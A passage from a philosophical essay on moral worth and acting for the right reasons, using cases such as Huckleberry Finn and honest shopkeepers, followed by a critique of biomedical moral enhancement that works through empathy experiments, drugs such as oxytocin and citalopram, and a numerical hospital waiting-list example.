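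Zoë Johnson King's 2020 version replaces knowledge with deliberateness. On her view, a person earns moral worth by doing the right thing deliberately, which is an achievement in the sense that the agent tries to act rightly and succeeds. Her objection to Sliwa concerns acts whose success is uncertain. A woman who swims out to a drowning boy does not know that she will reach him, so she does not know as she swims that she is rescuing him. If she does reach him, it would be odd to deny her credit because she lacked that knowledge. One can reply that the right thing to do was to try, and that she knew she was trying.

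On the features account, it is enough that Clara saw that the money was the girl's and handed it over. On Sliwa's rightness account, she must have handed it over because that was right, and nothing said so far settles whether she did. Some people return lost property just because they like things to be in their proper place.

Dora does not act for the right reasons on either account. She acted on a false belief that a charity would receive the proceeds, not on a right-making fact. Suppose she also thought that going was right because of the charity, and went partly because she thought it was right. She would then have had a concern for rightness and a true belief that going was right, but Sliwa could still deny her credit, because that belief was true by luck and so was not knowledge. Johnson King could say that Dora did not deliberately do the right thing, but that depends on what doing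 something deliberately involves, which Singh complains Johnson King never explains.

### Huckleberry Finn

The two accounts disagree most sharply about Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes that Jim is the property of Miss Watson and that helping him escape is stealing. He looks for an excuse to go on helping, finds none, and resolves to turn Jim in. When a perfect opportunity comes, he cannot do it. He accuses himself of weakness and decides that he may as well give up on morality and remain a bad boy.

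Arpaly thinks that whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him. If it was some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, then he did not act for a reason and deserves no credit. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the story into moral philosophy in 1974, reads Huck roughly this way, as a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly prefers another reading. As Huck talks to Jim, he constantly takes in evidence that Jim is a person like himself. He never reflects on this evidence, but it changes how he treats Jim, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to him. When the chance to betray Jim comes, Huck is reluctant largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. Jim's personhood is a right-making feature of helping him, so on the features account Huck deserves credit.

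On the rightness account, Huck deserves no credit, since he was sure that he was doing wrong. Sliwa and Johnson King accept this. They argue that if Arpaly has described Huck's mind correctly, he did the right thing by accident. Many readers find this hard to believe, and according to *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley 2022), philosophers often regard the features account's verdict on Huck as one of its significant virtues.

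Singh wants to give Huck credit without accepting Arpaly's explanation. He objects that she doesn't explain why Jim's personhood should move Huck at all. If Huck attaches no moral importance to Jim's personhood, he begins to look like someone with an odd fixation on it. Singh suggests that Huck tacitly recognises Jim's personhood as a moral reason to help. He borrows Alex Worsnip's term "cryptonormative judgment" for a judgement about what one ought to do that the person making it presents as something else.

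This may well be true of Huck, but it is hard to see what evidence would support it. Huck sincerely says that helping Jim is wrong, so the only sign of his hidden judgement is that Jim's personhood moves him, and Arpaly already accepts that it does. Singh's reading also makes the disagreement less clear, because if a boy can judge an act right while fully and consciously believing it is wrong, then acting because an act is right no longer differs much from responding to what makes it right.

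Arpaly thinks some decent acts against one's principles earn more credit than others. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had bouts of compassion for the regime's victims. He called them weakness of will, blamed fatigue, and usually overcame them easily. Suppose that one evening, too tired to resist, he lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, and does it for the same reasons as Huck. His act impresses us much less. Arpaly therefore adds a second clause to her account, that other things being equal, an agent deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern that led to her act. By moral concern she means concern for what in fact matters morally, not for what the agent takes morality to be. Huck would therefore deserve more credit if his concern for Jim were stronger, but strengthening Ron's wish to do right would not earn him any.

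### The charge of fetishism

A fifth shopkeeper, Edith, gives exact change solely because it is right. She has no interest in why it is right. Her customers and their coins matter to her only because her duty happens to involve them.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that caring about morality in Edith's way is a fetish. He wrote that good people care non-derivatively about honesty, about how their children and friends fare, about justice and equality, and "not just one thing: doing what they believe to be right". Portmore's *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters* also cites Michael Stocker's complaint that it would be disturbing to learn that someone had rescued a drowning child out of concern for duty and not for the child.

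Arpaly describes a related fault in Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth after a love affair collapses, but loses interest in orphans as soon as the next lover appears. Arpaly thinks Madame Bovary is in love with the romance of morality, as some people are in love with love. Edith is harder to fault and perhaps stranger because, unlike Madame Bovary, she doesn't want anything for herself out of being good.

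Defenders of the rightness account reply that wanting to do right need not take Edith's form. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir distinguishes a concern for being moral from a rigorous obsession with morality and from a refusal to examine hard moral questions. A woman can want to do right by her children and also love them, and most people who want to do right are like her. Singh adds that a concern for rightness has work to do. When someone has to choose between keeping a promise to one friend and visiting another in hospital, she needs to care which of them matters more on this occasion, and he doubts that anyone could even begin to weigh the two without some concern for doing the right thing. (Arpaly thinks that people can.)

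These replies show that a concern for rightness is not always a fetish. They are a weaker defence of the rightness account, because Edith satisfies it. She knows that giving exact change is right and does it for that reason, so on Sliwa's conditions her act has moral worth even though she does not care about the girl. In one respect she is a better shopkeeper than Beth, since she would not shortchange the rude old man. But if someone convinced her that keeping back a coin was right, she would keep it, and nothing in her attitude to her customers would make her hesitate.

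### Combining the accounts

Each account gives full credit to people who seem to lack something. Singh illustrates this with two cases. Anna can tell a friend a hard truth or spare her feelings with a lie. She cares deeply about truthfulness and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without stopping to think. Truth does matter more here, so Anna acts rightly and is moved by a feature that makes her act right. Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do, and it is. But he thinks that doing right consists in benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Singh denies that either of them deserves credit for doing the right thing, because Anna never considered whether her friend's pain might matter more, and Simon's idea of rightness is so mistaken that his act is right only by luck.

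Another of Singh's cases is less persuasive. Jack, a surgeon out hiking, saves a stranger from a snakebite because saving lives interests him, but he sees nothing morally significant in it. Singh thinks Jack deserves no more credit than a man who simply likes draining venom out of wounds. The example works only if we imagine Jack's interest as a sort of hobby. If he wants the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake, most people would call that caring about him, and it's not obvious what a further thought about morality would add.

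Simon would probably fail Sliwa's knowledge condition. But Singh points out that a defender of the features account could similarly require the agent to know which features make her act right. Then it is the knowledge that excludes cases of acting rightly by accident, whatever one thinks the right reason is.

Singh's proposal combines the two motives. He holds that a right action has moral worth if and only if the person does it "on the basis of sufficient moral reasons as such". Moral reasons are sufficient when they favour the act strongly enough to make it right. A person acts on them *as such* when she acts on them because she takes them to be sufficient. On this view, the thought that the act is right is not an additional reason. Clara's reason for handing over the coins is still that they belong to the girl, and she acts on it because she thinks it settles what she ought to do. Anna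 does not meet this condition because she has no interest in what the balance of reasons favours.

Several other philosophers have tried to close the same gap. Toppinen (2018), in *From Duty for the Right Reasons*, describes Michonne, who wants both to save some villagers and to do the right thing, and says that when both desires move her, it is no accident that she acts rightly. Cunningham defends the Know How View, on which a person deserves credit only if she shows at least a minimally correct understanding of why the features that move her matter. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, thinks the features account needs no second motive, because the apparent accident disappears once we take conditional reasons into account. One could apply this idea to Anna by saying that the truth of something is a reason to tell a friend only if it will not hurt the friend too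 badly. Acting on that whole reason would require sensitivity to the hurt, which Anna lacks.

Isserow instead makes moral worth easier to earn. On her pluralist view, an act has moral worth if the person is motivated either by the thought that it is right or by the features that explain why it is right. Suppose, for example, that someone carries an old man's groceries to his car out of compassion, or helps her younger brother with his homework because she wants to help him. Nobody would wait to find out whether she also respected the moral law before praising her. But Isserow also finds it admirable to act on one's moral convictions, as long as one has good grounds for them. She therefore agrees with the critics that a person can earn moral worth without a sense of duty, but rejects their claim that a sense of duty cannot earn it.

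Isserow can praise Huck, and Edith too if her belief is well founded. Isserow also seems committed to praising Anna. Readers who think Anna got lucky will prefer Singh's view, but will then have to explain Huck's case.

This choice may be less stark than it looks. A contributor to the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2025) calls the opposition between the Humean and Kantian traditions exaggerated and a bit silly. The contributor argues that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it, and that they earn "extra credit" when they deliberately do good in a way that puts their caring into practice. On this view, Huck would earn credit for caring but no extra credit, because he doesn't deliberately do right, and Edith would earn credit for trying but not for caring about her customers. This seems closer to how people judge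 each other than a single verdict of worthy or unworthy.

### Right reasons and reliability

The claim that a motive led to a right act by no accident is about how that one act came about. It differs from the claim that the agent would also have acted rightly in other circumstances, though Kant's phrase "contingent and precarious" encourages people to confuse the two. Singh argues that the phrase is misleading, because a self-interested shopkeeper would deserve no moral credit even if self-interest led him to the right act with extreme reliability. The connection that matters to Singh is between the agent's motive and the rightness of the act, and he denies that it is a matter of what would happen in other possible situations.

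Markovits, by contrast, gives the example of a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save a group of strangers. Had his dog needed rescuing at the same moment, he would have left the strangers to save the dog, which we can assume would have been wrong. Markovits holds that this does not diminish the rescue he did carry out, because he acted for the reason that made it right, which was that people were in danger. If she is correct, a person can act for the right reasons and still be quite likely to act wrongly when something he loves more is at stake.

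Portmore would give Huck less credit. He imagines that Huck cares so much about Jim's freedom that he would have helped him escape even if he knew that Jim planned to kill several children in revenge. In that case, it was just luck that Huck's motives led him to do right. Portmore concludes that moral worth requires an appropriate concern for everyone the act might affect, or more generally for whatever ultimately matters.

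Portmore supports this with the case of two doctors, Slice and Patch, who can save a dying patient only if Slice cuts and Patch stitches. Both want him dead, and each has decided to go golfing whatever the other does. Since half an operation would only make his death agonising, each ought to stay away, given the other's plans. Portmore stipulates that each goes golfing out of concern to do what is obligatory or, in a second version, out of concern for the feature that makes it obligatory. Both accounts would then imply that the doctors deserve praise, which is absurd. But the stipulation is hard to accept. Each would have gone golfing even if the other had been ready to operate, so concern for duty doesn't seem to be why they went.

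Fearnley tries to keep the features account while adding a moderate demand for reliability. She requires that the agent do the right thing for the right reasons, and that the agent would also do so across a range of *normal* circumstances. The more of these circumstances there are, the more praise the agent deserves. Fearnley counts circumstances as normal if they fit both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. This restriction keeps the demand from becoming absurd. Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity, would have dropped out if she had fallen and broken her ankle at the start, but this doesn't count against her because such an injury is abnormal. Fearnley excuses the dog-lover in the same way, because dogs and groups of strangers rarely need rescuing at the same moment.

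Fearnley's version deals well with mixed motives. A politician volunteers at a food bank because she wants to relieve hardship and also because it will help her career. On the usual statement of the features account, she deserves credit if either motive would have been enough by itself. But suppose the press runs a story calling her a hypocrite, and she stays at home. Hostile stories about politicians are normal. If her concern for the poor would fail in many situations like this, Fearnley concludes that she isn't praiseworthy for volunteering.

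Isserow (2019) presents a harder case for Fearnley in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*. Two parents make great sacrifices for their children's wellbeing, but they are so devoted that they would refuse to let their children bear a tiny burden that would greatly benefit many poorer children. Isserow thinks their actual sacrifices still deserve praise, and infers that moral praise does not depend on what people would do in other circumstances. Fearnley agrees that the parents deserve praise. She explains that her test is only whether they would make the same sacrifice in circumstances where it was still right.

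This reply saves Fearnley's account but limits what the account can show about a person. Her test measures how much it takes to stop a good motive, not whether the motive stops when it should. The parents pass the test easily, yet their devotion would lead them to wrong other people's children.

It is also doubtful that robustness confers moral worth. Fearnley describes the counterfactuals as a proxy for the strength of the motive, but Arpaly can account for strength without them. She compares three people who give to charity. One would keep giving through a severe depression, another gives as long as nothing serious troubles her, and the third gives on a Sunday morning because a charity has phoned and her credit card is near the bed. Arpaly thinks all three give for moral reasons, just as someone who asks for milk instead of cream on a whim still asks for it because of her health. They differ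 in how much they care, and so in how much praise they deserve. Grief may therefore show only how strong a benefactor's motive is, whereas Kant thought it revealed a different motive.

The strength of someone's desire to do good is not a simple measure of how much credit they deserve, either. Fearnley imagines two colleagues, Lola and Kirke, who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF for the right reasons. Kirke paces about for hours because his desire to help barely outweighs his desire to keep the money. Lola has no wish to keep hers and gives it at once. Kirke's desire to help might well be stronger, since it had more to overcome. In a later book, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make credit depend on the strength of the desire that an act manifests. Fearnley objects that they would have to praise Kirke more, which would penalise Lola for not being greedy.

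None of these accounts guarantees that an agent who acts for the right reasons once will do so again. The features account implies that she was sensitive to at least one thing that matters on at least one occasion. If her concern lasts, she will tend to respond to the same feature when she meets it again, but she may be blind to others, as Anna is. Singh's account implies a wider sensitivity, since his agent must care about the balance of reasons and so notice the weighty considerations on each side. But this agent can still lack the facts or give in next time, as Clara may when her rent is due.

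How someone would act in other circumstances is still good evidence of why she acted as she did. We learn something about Arthur's reason for treating this girl honestly if we discover that he would short-change a child whose parents were abroad. The fact that the dog-lover would have chosen his dog shows how he ranks strangers and dogs, but not that he was indifferent to the strangers when he risked his life for them.

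### Acting for a reason without deliberating

A man slips on an icy pavement, and the woman behind him catches his arm before she has time to think. One might conclude that she acted on impulse and not for a reason, and that only people who stop and think can act with moral worth.

Arpaly thinks this rests on a mistaken picture of the mind as neatly divided between reason on one side and feeling and instinct on the other. Epistemologists and psychologists have long maintained that people can know something without knowing that they know it, and act for a reason without knowing that they do. She describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates with their work. His theory is terrible, but he notices when people are struggling and helps them. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for helping, although he would reject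 his reason for doing so if anyone put it to him.

An act done without deliberation can still be a response to a particular fact. The woman on the pavement caught the man because he was falling. If he had been crouching to tie his shoe, she would have walked round him, and she let go once he had his balance. A sneeze or a blink doesn't respond to anyone's need in this way. Arpaly also thinks that caring about something shapes what a person notices. A bird lover sees the bird on the roof that others miss, and someone who cares about people notices sooner when one of them is in distress. The woman's concern may have made her watch how the old man was walking on the ice before she moved to catch him.

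On the features account, her act has moral worth if she caught him because he would otherwise be hurt. The rightness account has more trouble with her case, because Isserow describes recent versions of the motive of duty as requiring it to be active in deliberation, and she did not deliberate. Herman's idea of duty as a limit on other motives fits better, since a limit can apply even when nobody is thinking about it. For example, a driver who never thinks about the speed limit may still keep to it, and would notice if she broke it.

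Singh needs a further distinction, because he denies Anna credit partly for failing to weigh one consideration against another. He does not require people to weigh every consideration, and allows them to overlook very weak ones. Anna had a serious reason against telling the truth and took no interest in it, whereas the woman had no significant reason against catching the man, so she had nothing to weigh. Her case would be more like Anna's if she had had a serious reason against catching him, such as having to drop a baby to do it, and had done it anyway without weighing that reason.

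The spontaneity of an act therefore doesn't by itself show whether it was done for the right reasons. Beth might give the girl a forgotten coin without thinking, and it would still matter whether she was responding to the girl's loss or to the smile she hoped to get. She might not be able to say which. Huck, too, thoroughly misunderstands his own best act when he calls it a failure of nerve.

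## Why stronger moral feeling can lead to wrong action

Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim conflicted with monstrous property rules, so stronger sympathy would have made him behave better. The rules of a hospital waiting list protect patients whom a sympathetic person may never have met, and similar sympathy for one patient can lead her to wrong the others.

Claim A is that stronger moral motivation does not guarantee right action. The argument is that anyone can do the right thing by luck, but to do it dependably a person must notice the relevant facts, weigh them correctly and act on the result. Strengthening a sentiment such as sympathy changes how strongly she acts on whatever arouses it, but need not change what she notices or how she weighs it. So if she was overlooking something important, or giving it too little weight, she may still do so when her sympathy grows, and she will then act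 on her mistake with more force.

The premise about noticing and weighing is the most doubtful. Caring affects attention, as Arpaly's bird lover shows, and someone with more sympathy will probably notice more distress. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who is otherwise hostile to empathy, grants this in *Against Empathy* (2011). A man who has said something hurtful may realise it only because he notices the other person's distress. But a person can notice more distress without noticing more of everything else that matters. With more sympathy, the helper at the back door of the museum would have noticed the thief's bad back sooner, but probably wouldn't have noticed the gilt frame any sooner.

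Also, the premise is only that stronger feeling need not improve how well a person weighs considerations. This rules out a guarantee of sound action, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises or whether strengthening a good feeling can make someone act worse than she did before.

### A place on the waiting list

Suppose Frances manages the waiting list for an operation, and the doctors have ranked the children on it by need. She has met one of them, a girl of eight, and could quietly move her up. The case and all its numbers are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together.

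Moving the girl up would do her 10 units of good and cost three other children 10 units each. Frances knows those three only as names, and a unit of their welfare moves her a fifth as much as a unit of the girl's. If *k* is the strength of her sympathy, the pull she feels towards moving the girl up is

*k* × (1 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = *k* × (10 − 6) = 4*k*.

Frances's sense of fairness creates a pull of strength 5 against moving the girl up. At present *k* is 1, so sympathy creates a pull of strength 4 in favor, and the girl waits her turn. Suppose a drug doubles Frances's sympathy for everyone, including the three strangers. The pull from sympathy rises to 8, and she moves the girl up, as she would at any *k* above 1.25. Her knowledge hasn't changed and she cares more about all four children, but she now does the wrong thing.

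Her weights were mistaken from the start, but her sense of fairness had kept them from affecting what she did. If she gave all four children a weight of 1, the sum in the brackets would be 10 − 30, or −20. Her sympathy would then count against moving the girl, and no increase in *k* could make her break the queue. She doesn't have to be completely impartial. If each stranger counts for at least a third as much as the girl, even very strong sympathy won't favour moving the girl up.

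Persson and Savulescu could fairly object that they want to enhance the sense of justice as well as altruism. If the drug strengthened both by the same factor *k*, sympathy would have a strength of 4*k* and the sense of justice 5*k*. Sympathy would remain the weaker motive, so Frances would keep to the queue at any dose.

| Change to Frances | Pull of sympathy | Resistance from fairness | What she does |
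|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Keeps the queue |
| Sympathy doubled | 8 | 5 | Moves the girl up |
| Sympathy doubled, all children weighted equally | −40 | 5 | Keeps the queue |
| Sympathy and fairness both doubled | 8 | 10 | Keeps the queue |
| Sympathy doubled, fairness raised by half | 8 | 7.5 | Moves the girl up |

This reply works only if the two dispositions grow at roughly the same rate, as the last row of the table shows, and only because Frances was already keeping the queue. If her sense of fairness had started at 3, she would have been breaking the queue already, and doubling both motives would change nothing, since 8 still exceeds 6. And since the sense of justice is a desire to do what one thinks just, it would not restrain her at all if she thought a frightened child ought to go first.

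Stronger sympathy helps when selfishness is the only obstacle. George is hurrying for a bus when a child falls off her bicycle in front of him. Stopping would do her 10 units of good and harm nobody else, but his wish to catch the bus has a strength of 15. At *k* = 1 his sympathy has a strength of only 10, so he walks past, but at *k* = 2 it rises to 20 and he stops. The drug would work on George as Persson and Savulescu promise, and they write mostly about weak-willed people like him.

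But most people are sometimes in George's position and sometimes in Frances's. Frances might hurry past the bicycle on her way to the hospital. Doubling her sympathy would make her stop for the child in the road but also, an hour later, push three children down the list. Whether she would act better overall depends on how often each kind of case comes up, which nobody seems to have counted, and on how much is at stake in each.

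### Experiments on sympathy and fairness

The psychologist Daniel Batson uses the term "empathic concern" for an emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he reports that laboratory experiments over 35 years quite strongly support the hypothesis that this emotion produces altruistic motivation, meaning motivation whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. If he is right, the sympathy in these experiments was not disguised self-interest, and any harm it did came from a motive that most people admire.

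*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments in which participants made a decision that affected other people's welfare. In one, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks, and the researchers led some participants to feel empathy for one of the workers. In the other, participants learned about a gravely ill child named Sheri Summers and could move her into a group that would get help immediately. Participants who had not been led to feel empathy tended to follow a principle of justice, while those who felt it were significantly more likely to violate that principle in favour of the person they felt for.

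In the task-assignment experiment, participants who had shown favouritism agreed with the others, when asked, that it was less fair and less moral. So empathy doesn't seem to have made them think the favoured worker deserved special treatment. Batson and colleagues conclude that altruism and the desire to uphold justice are independent motives, which sometimes align and sometimes conflict.

Sympathy seems to have caused people here to fail to do what they believed was right. This is a problem for Persson and Savulescu, who recommend stronger sympathy partly as a remedy for that failure.

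The experiments support the assumption that sympathy for one person can overcome a sense of fairness that the agent still has. But they made people feel for one particular person, which made that person count for more relative to everyone else, whereas the imagined drug multiplied Frances's sympathy for all four children. So they don't show what would happen if someone's general capacity for sympathy increased. They also induced the feeling for only one laboratory session, so they don't test the effects of a lasting trait.

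It is also uncertain how reliably induced empathy changes behaviour. Economists and psychologists often test generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* describes an experiment with real money in which participants saw displays of suffering recipients. When empathy was not induced, participants tended to divide the money equitably. When it was, they were willing to give the sufferer more than 70%, and their increased empathic feelings explained the change. This is another case of sympathy overriding a norm of equal division, though few would call it wrong, since the money was the participants' to give.

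*Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* (2019) reported a different result. In the experiment, 474 participants split €10 with an unknown recipient, either evenly or by keeping €8 and giving €2. An exercise in taking the recipient's perspective made participants feel more empathy but didn't affect how they split the money. The sample was large enough that the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size usual in social psychology. The two experiments may have differed because the recipient in the other one was visibly suffering, or because offering only two splits in this one hid small changes in generosity.

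Prinz likewise doubts that empathy motivates people much, and cites evidence that it promotes helping only when helping requires little sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply that this is inconsistent with his complaint that empathy leads people to favour those they feel for, since it could do so only by motivating them. The objection is fair, and it applies to the wider debate too. If strengthening people's feelings hardly changed what they did, sympathy would be less likely to cause favouritism in a queue, but there would also be little reason to enhance it.

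More empathy can also lead to less help. Prinz cites evidence that sharing someone's distress can interfere with helping, and suggests that a person who is made unhappy by another's unhappiness may just withdraw. Similarly, Persson and Savulescu say that someone who feels for a person writhing in pain, but can't relieve it, may move to where he can't see the person. A nurse whose sympathy doubled might find reasons to spend less time on the ward with the patients in the worst pain.

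The queue example assumes that changing *k* does not change the weights. *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration* (Jenkins, 2019) gives some reason to doubt this. In three experiments, people considered an accident victim whose suffering could end only with death. Participants who felt more empathy were more inclined to let the victim die. They preferred this more strongly for friends than for strangers, and more strongly for victims whose perspective they had taken than for those they considered from a distance. The preference was also stronger when the victim remained alert and in pain.

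Empathy seems here to have made people care more about ending a person's suffering relative to prolonging that person's life. These were imagined cases, and it may sometimes be right to let a suffering person die. But the result makes it harder to argue that stronger feeling will by itself correct how people weigh things. The change favoured what is easiest to feel when one imagines being the victim, and the victim's pain is much easier to imagine than the years of life the victim would lose.

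### Citalopram and oxytocin

The philosophers who took moral enhancement seriously around 2010 could point to drugs that people already used. Douglas mentions several in his 2015 survey, including the hormone oxytocin, the beta-blocker propranolol, and antidepressants that act on serotonin.

In one of the experiments he cites, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity. They concluded in 2010 that serotonin affects moral judgement and behaviour by making people more averse to harming others. Volunteers on the drug were more likely to consider it forbidden to kill one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection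 leaving both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer harms the player who made it, but is also the only way to stand up for fairness.

This resembles the queue example, but with aversion to harming in place of sympathy. A feeling that most people consider good grew stronger, and people became less willing to enforce a fair division. Whether they behaved better or worse is debatable. Those who think people should accept a small insult rather than make everyone poorer will approve of the drug's effect, but those who think unfair people get away with too much won't.

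John Harris and Sarah Chan replied to Crockett's team in the same journal under the title "Moral behavior is not what it seems". Douglas cites their reply alongside Harris's claim that tinkering with emotions does not enhance morality at all. Even if that claim is too strong, greater reluctance to harm is a moral improvement only if people were too willing to harm before, and an experiment can't establish that by measuring how reluctant they became. In the dilemmas, people disagree about whether killing one person to save several is wrong, and a stronger aversion to killing doesn't support either answer.

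Oxytocin at first looked more promising, because Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that it increased trust. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues later repeated that work with a much larger sample and, in 2020, reported no overall effect. In 2010, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that, in conflicts between groups, men given oxytocin as a nasal spray trusted and cooperated more with their own group than men given a placebo did. They were also readier to act defensively against a threatening rival group. Researchers call this pattern parochial altruism. In 2011 the team reported that oxytocin promoted ethnocentrism, mostly by making men favour their own group and to a lesser extent by making them think worse of outsiders.

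If these findings are right, oxytocin would affect Frances worse than the imagined drug did. Suppose she thinks of the girl as one of her own people, and the hormone raises the girl's weight from 1 to 1.5 while leaving the strangers' at 0.2. The sum in the brackets becomes 15 − 6, so sympathy pulls with strength 9 even at *k* = 1, and Frances breaks the queue.

But these were single doses given to volunteers in artificial tasks, and De Dreu's participants were all men. The experiments can't show how someone would treat her colleagues and neighbours after taking such a drug for a year, but they count against the assumption that whatever makes people kinder makes them kinder to everyone.

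Propranolol may be a counterexample to the pessimistic view. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, reported in 2012 that it reduced implicit negative racial bias. A drug that did this outside the laboratory might change a person's weights instead of her *k*, because it would weaken a bias that had made some people count for less. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) describes James, a judge who might want such a drug. James grew up in a racist environment and knows that his emotional responses still make him recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants.

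Harris thinks education is the obvious remedy for a man with a racial aversion, because such aversions probably rest on false beliefs. Douglas replies that psychologists have found forms of racial aversion that don't depend on false stereotypes. Even an aversion that began with a false belief may respond to direct treatment. Gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders, for example, even if the patient still believes the spiders are poisonous.

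James's case supports direct intervention much more strongly than Frances's does. If only the aversion distorts his sentencing, weakening it lets him give each defendant's situation the weight he already thinks it deserves. He would not need more sympathy, and more might even make him a worse judge. Douglas points out that strong sympathy for victims can get in the way of hearing a criminal case impartially, although it is useful in someone well placed to help them through charity. Prinz cites research in which jurors gave harsher sentences when the victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when the defendant showed regret. But how readily victims cry in public has little to do with how badly they were injured.

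### More sympathy in response to reasons

Persson and Savulescu would say that the drug in the queue example is not the kind of enhancement they mean. When Harris worried that enhanced sympathy would bypass reasoning, they replied that enhancement means being capable of feeling more sympathy "in response to reasons for it". They hold that sympathy is always a reaction to something a person has considered, such as somebody's suffering. A drug that clouded people's awareness of suffering therefore couldn't increase their capacity for sympathy.

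This condition is a good answer to the fear of a pill that makes people tearful at random, but it is less clear that it protects the other children on the waiting list. The girl's illness is a reason to feel sympathy for her. When Frances's sympathy doubles, she responds more strongly to that reason and to the illnesses of the three strangers. Her sympathy is still a response to reasons and the drug hasn't clouded her mind, so she meets the condition, but she still moves the girl ahead of the other children.

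A stricter reading of the condition would require a person's sympathy to be proportionate to the reasons for it. Frances would then have to feel as much for each of the three strangers as she does for the girl, provided their needs were equally great. As the calculation with equal weights showed, stronger sympathy could then never make her break the queue. But this reading builds correct weighing into the definition, much as Aristotle's full virtue includes a grasp of reasons that natural virtue lacks. Genuine moral enhancement could not lead Frances astray in this way, but before calling a drug a moral enhancer, one would have to show that it made people feel sympathy in the right proportions, not just more of it.

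Persson and Savulescu grant that sympathy is often misdirected and needs sound judgement alongside it, so they in effect accept Claim A. They expect biomedical means to work because the capacity for sympathy seems to have a biological basis. In support, they cite the generalisation that women have more sympathy than men, and suggest that men could become more like women in this respect. Even if that is correct, it concerns how much sympathy people have, not whether those with more of it distribute it any better between the girl they have met and the names further down the list.

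Their later paper addresses the distribution of sympathy. It responds to Prinz and to the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. Persson and Savulescu accept most of the criticisms. Empathy favours people who are close in space and time, and it is harder to feel for someone whose dirt or deformity is off-putting. Bloom also calls empathy "innumerate", and they agree that nobody can empathise with people in proportion to their number. But they don't conclude that people would be better off without empathy, because they think people who lost it might stop caring about anyone's welfare, including their own beyond the present moment.

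They propose using reasoning to correct empathy. Empathy in their sense is a kind of imagining, which a person can do at will as well as automatically. Someone who expects acute pain later today imagines it at once and is alarmed, but the same pain a year away hardly troubles him. He can reason that it will be just as bad when it comes and make himself imagine it, and he will then care more about avoiding it. Someone repelled by a dirty, disfigured man can likewise reflect that the man isn't to blame for his looks and suffers no less because of them, and can try to imagine what he feels. When many people are suffering, one can imagine the suffering of one of them and remember that everyone else's is just as real.

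Frances could do this by picking one of the three names, imagining that child's fear and pain as vividly as she imagines the girl's, and reminding herself that there are two more like him. If this raised each stranger's weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the sum in the brackets would fall from 4 to 1, and her sympathy would have to increase fivefold to match her sense of fairness. So reflective empathy can make a large difference without succeeding completely, which matters because Persson and Savulescu admit that people will probably never care about a large group as much as they ideally should.

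Prinz calls Hume's advice to take up a general point of view bad psychology, because people rarely follow it and empathy is probably the greatest obstacle to their doing so. A televised appeal can make viewers feel for the starving people on the screen, but nobody can cultivate empathy for every person in need. Prinz would rather people relied on emotions like anger at injustice and guilt about environmental damage, which respond to kinds of action and not to particular individuals. People can be angry about a genocide, for example, without being able to picture any of its victims.

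Persson and Savulescu seem right that compassion and concern, which Bloom prefers to empathy, are just as biased towards the near and the familiar. Prinz's preference for anger may be sounder in the case of genocide, but strengthening anger at injustice would have the same problem as strengthening sympathy. An angrier person will not be any better at working out who committed the injustice, or whether it was one. Claim A therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to empathy. Clara's concern for what belongs to whom involves about as little warm feeling as a moral motive can, and increasing it would only make her more determined to return the envelope to whoever she thought owned it.

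If reflective empathy does work, it is because reflection corrects the weights. A drug might help by making deliberate imagining easier or more vivid. But it would presumably also make automatic imagining more vivid, and people automatically imagine the situation of whoever is in the room first. Reflection also needs some motivation to get started. Persson and Savulescu think that a person's reason and the faint empathy she already feels may be enough. A person with stronger sympathy might well be readier to make the effort for a stranger, but she might also be so absorbed in the girl in front of her that she never thinks to make it.

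Persson and Savulescu also argue that altruistic concern supports a sense of justice. If so, whatever strengthened Frances's sympathy might strengthen her fairness too. Her fairness would have to rise by at least 60%, from 5 to 8, to keep her from breaking the queue when her sympathy doubled. The experiments by Batson's team suggest that such a rise doesn't happen automatically, at least in the short term. When participants felt more for one person, more of them favoured that person, even though they still thought it unfair.

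### Blunt tools and the balance of dispositions

Harris doubts that real drugs would do just what their makers intended, as the imagined ones have so far. As Douglas reports it, Harris argues that the traits that lead to wickedness are the same ones that any moral life requires. If this is right, nobody can become better by having a trait removed or greatly amplified. Improvement would take fine-tuning, but the tools people are likely to have would have effects that are hard to predict and hard to limit to one disposition.

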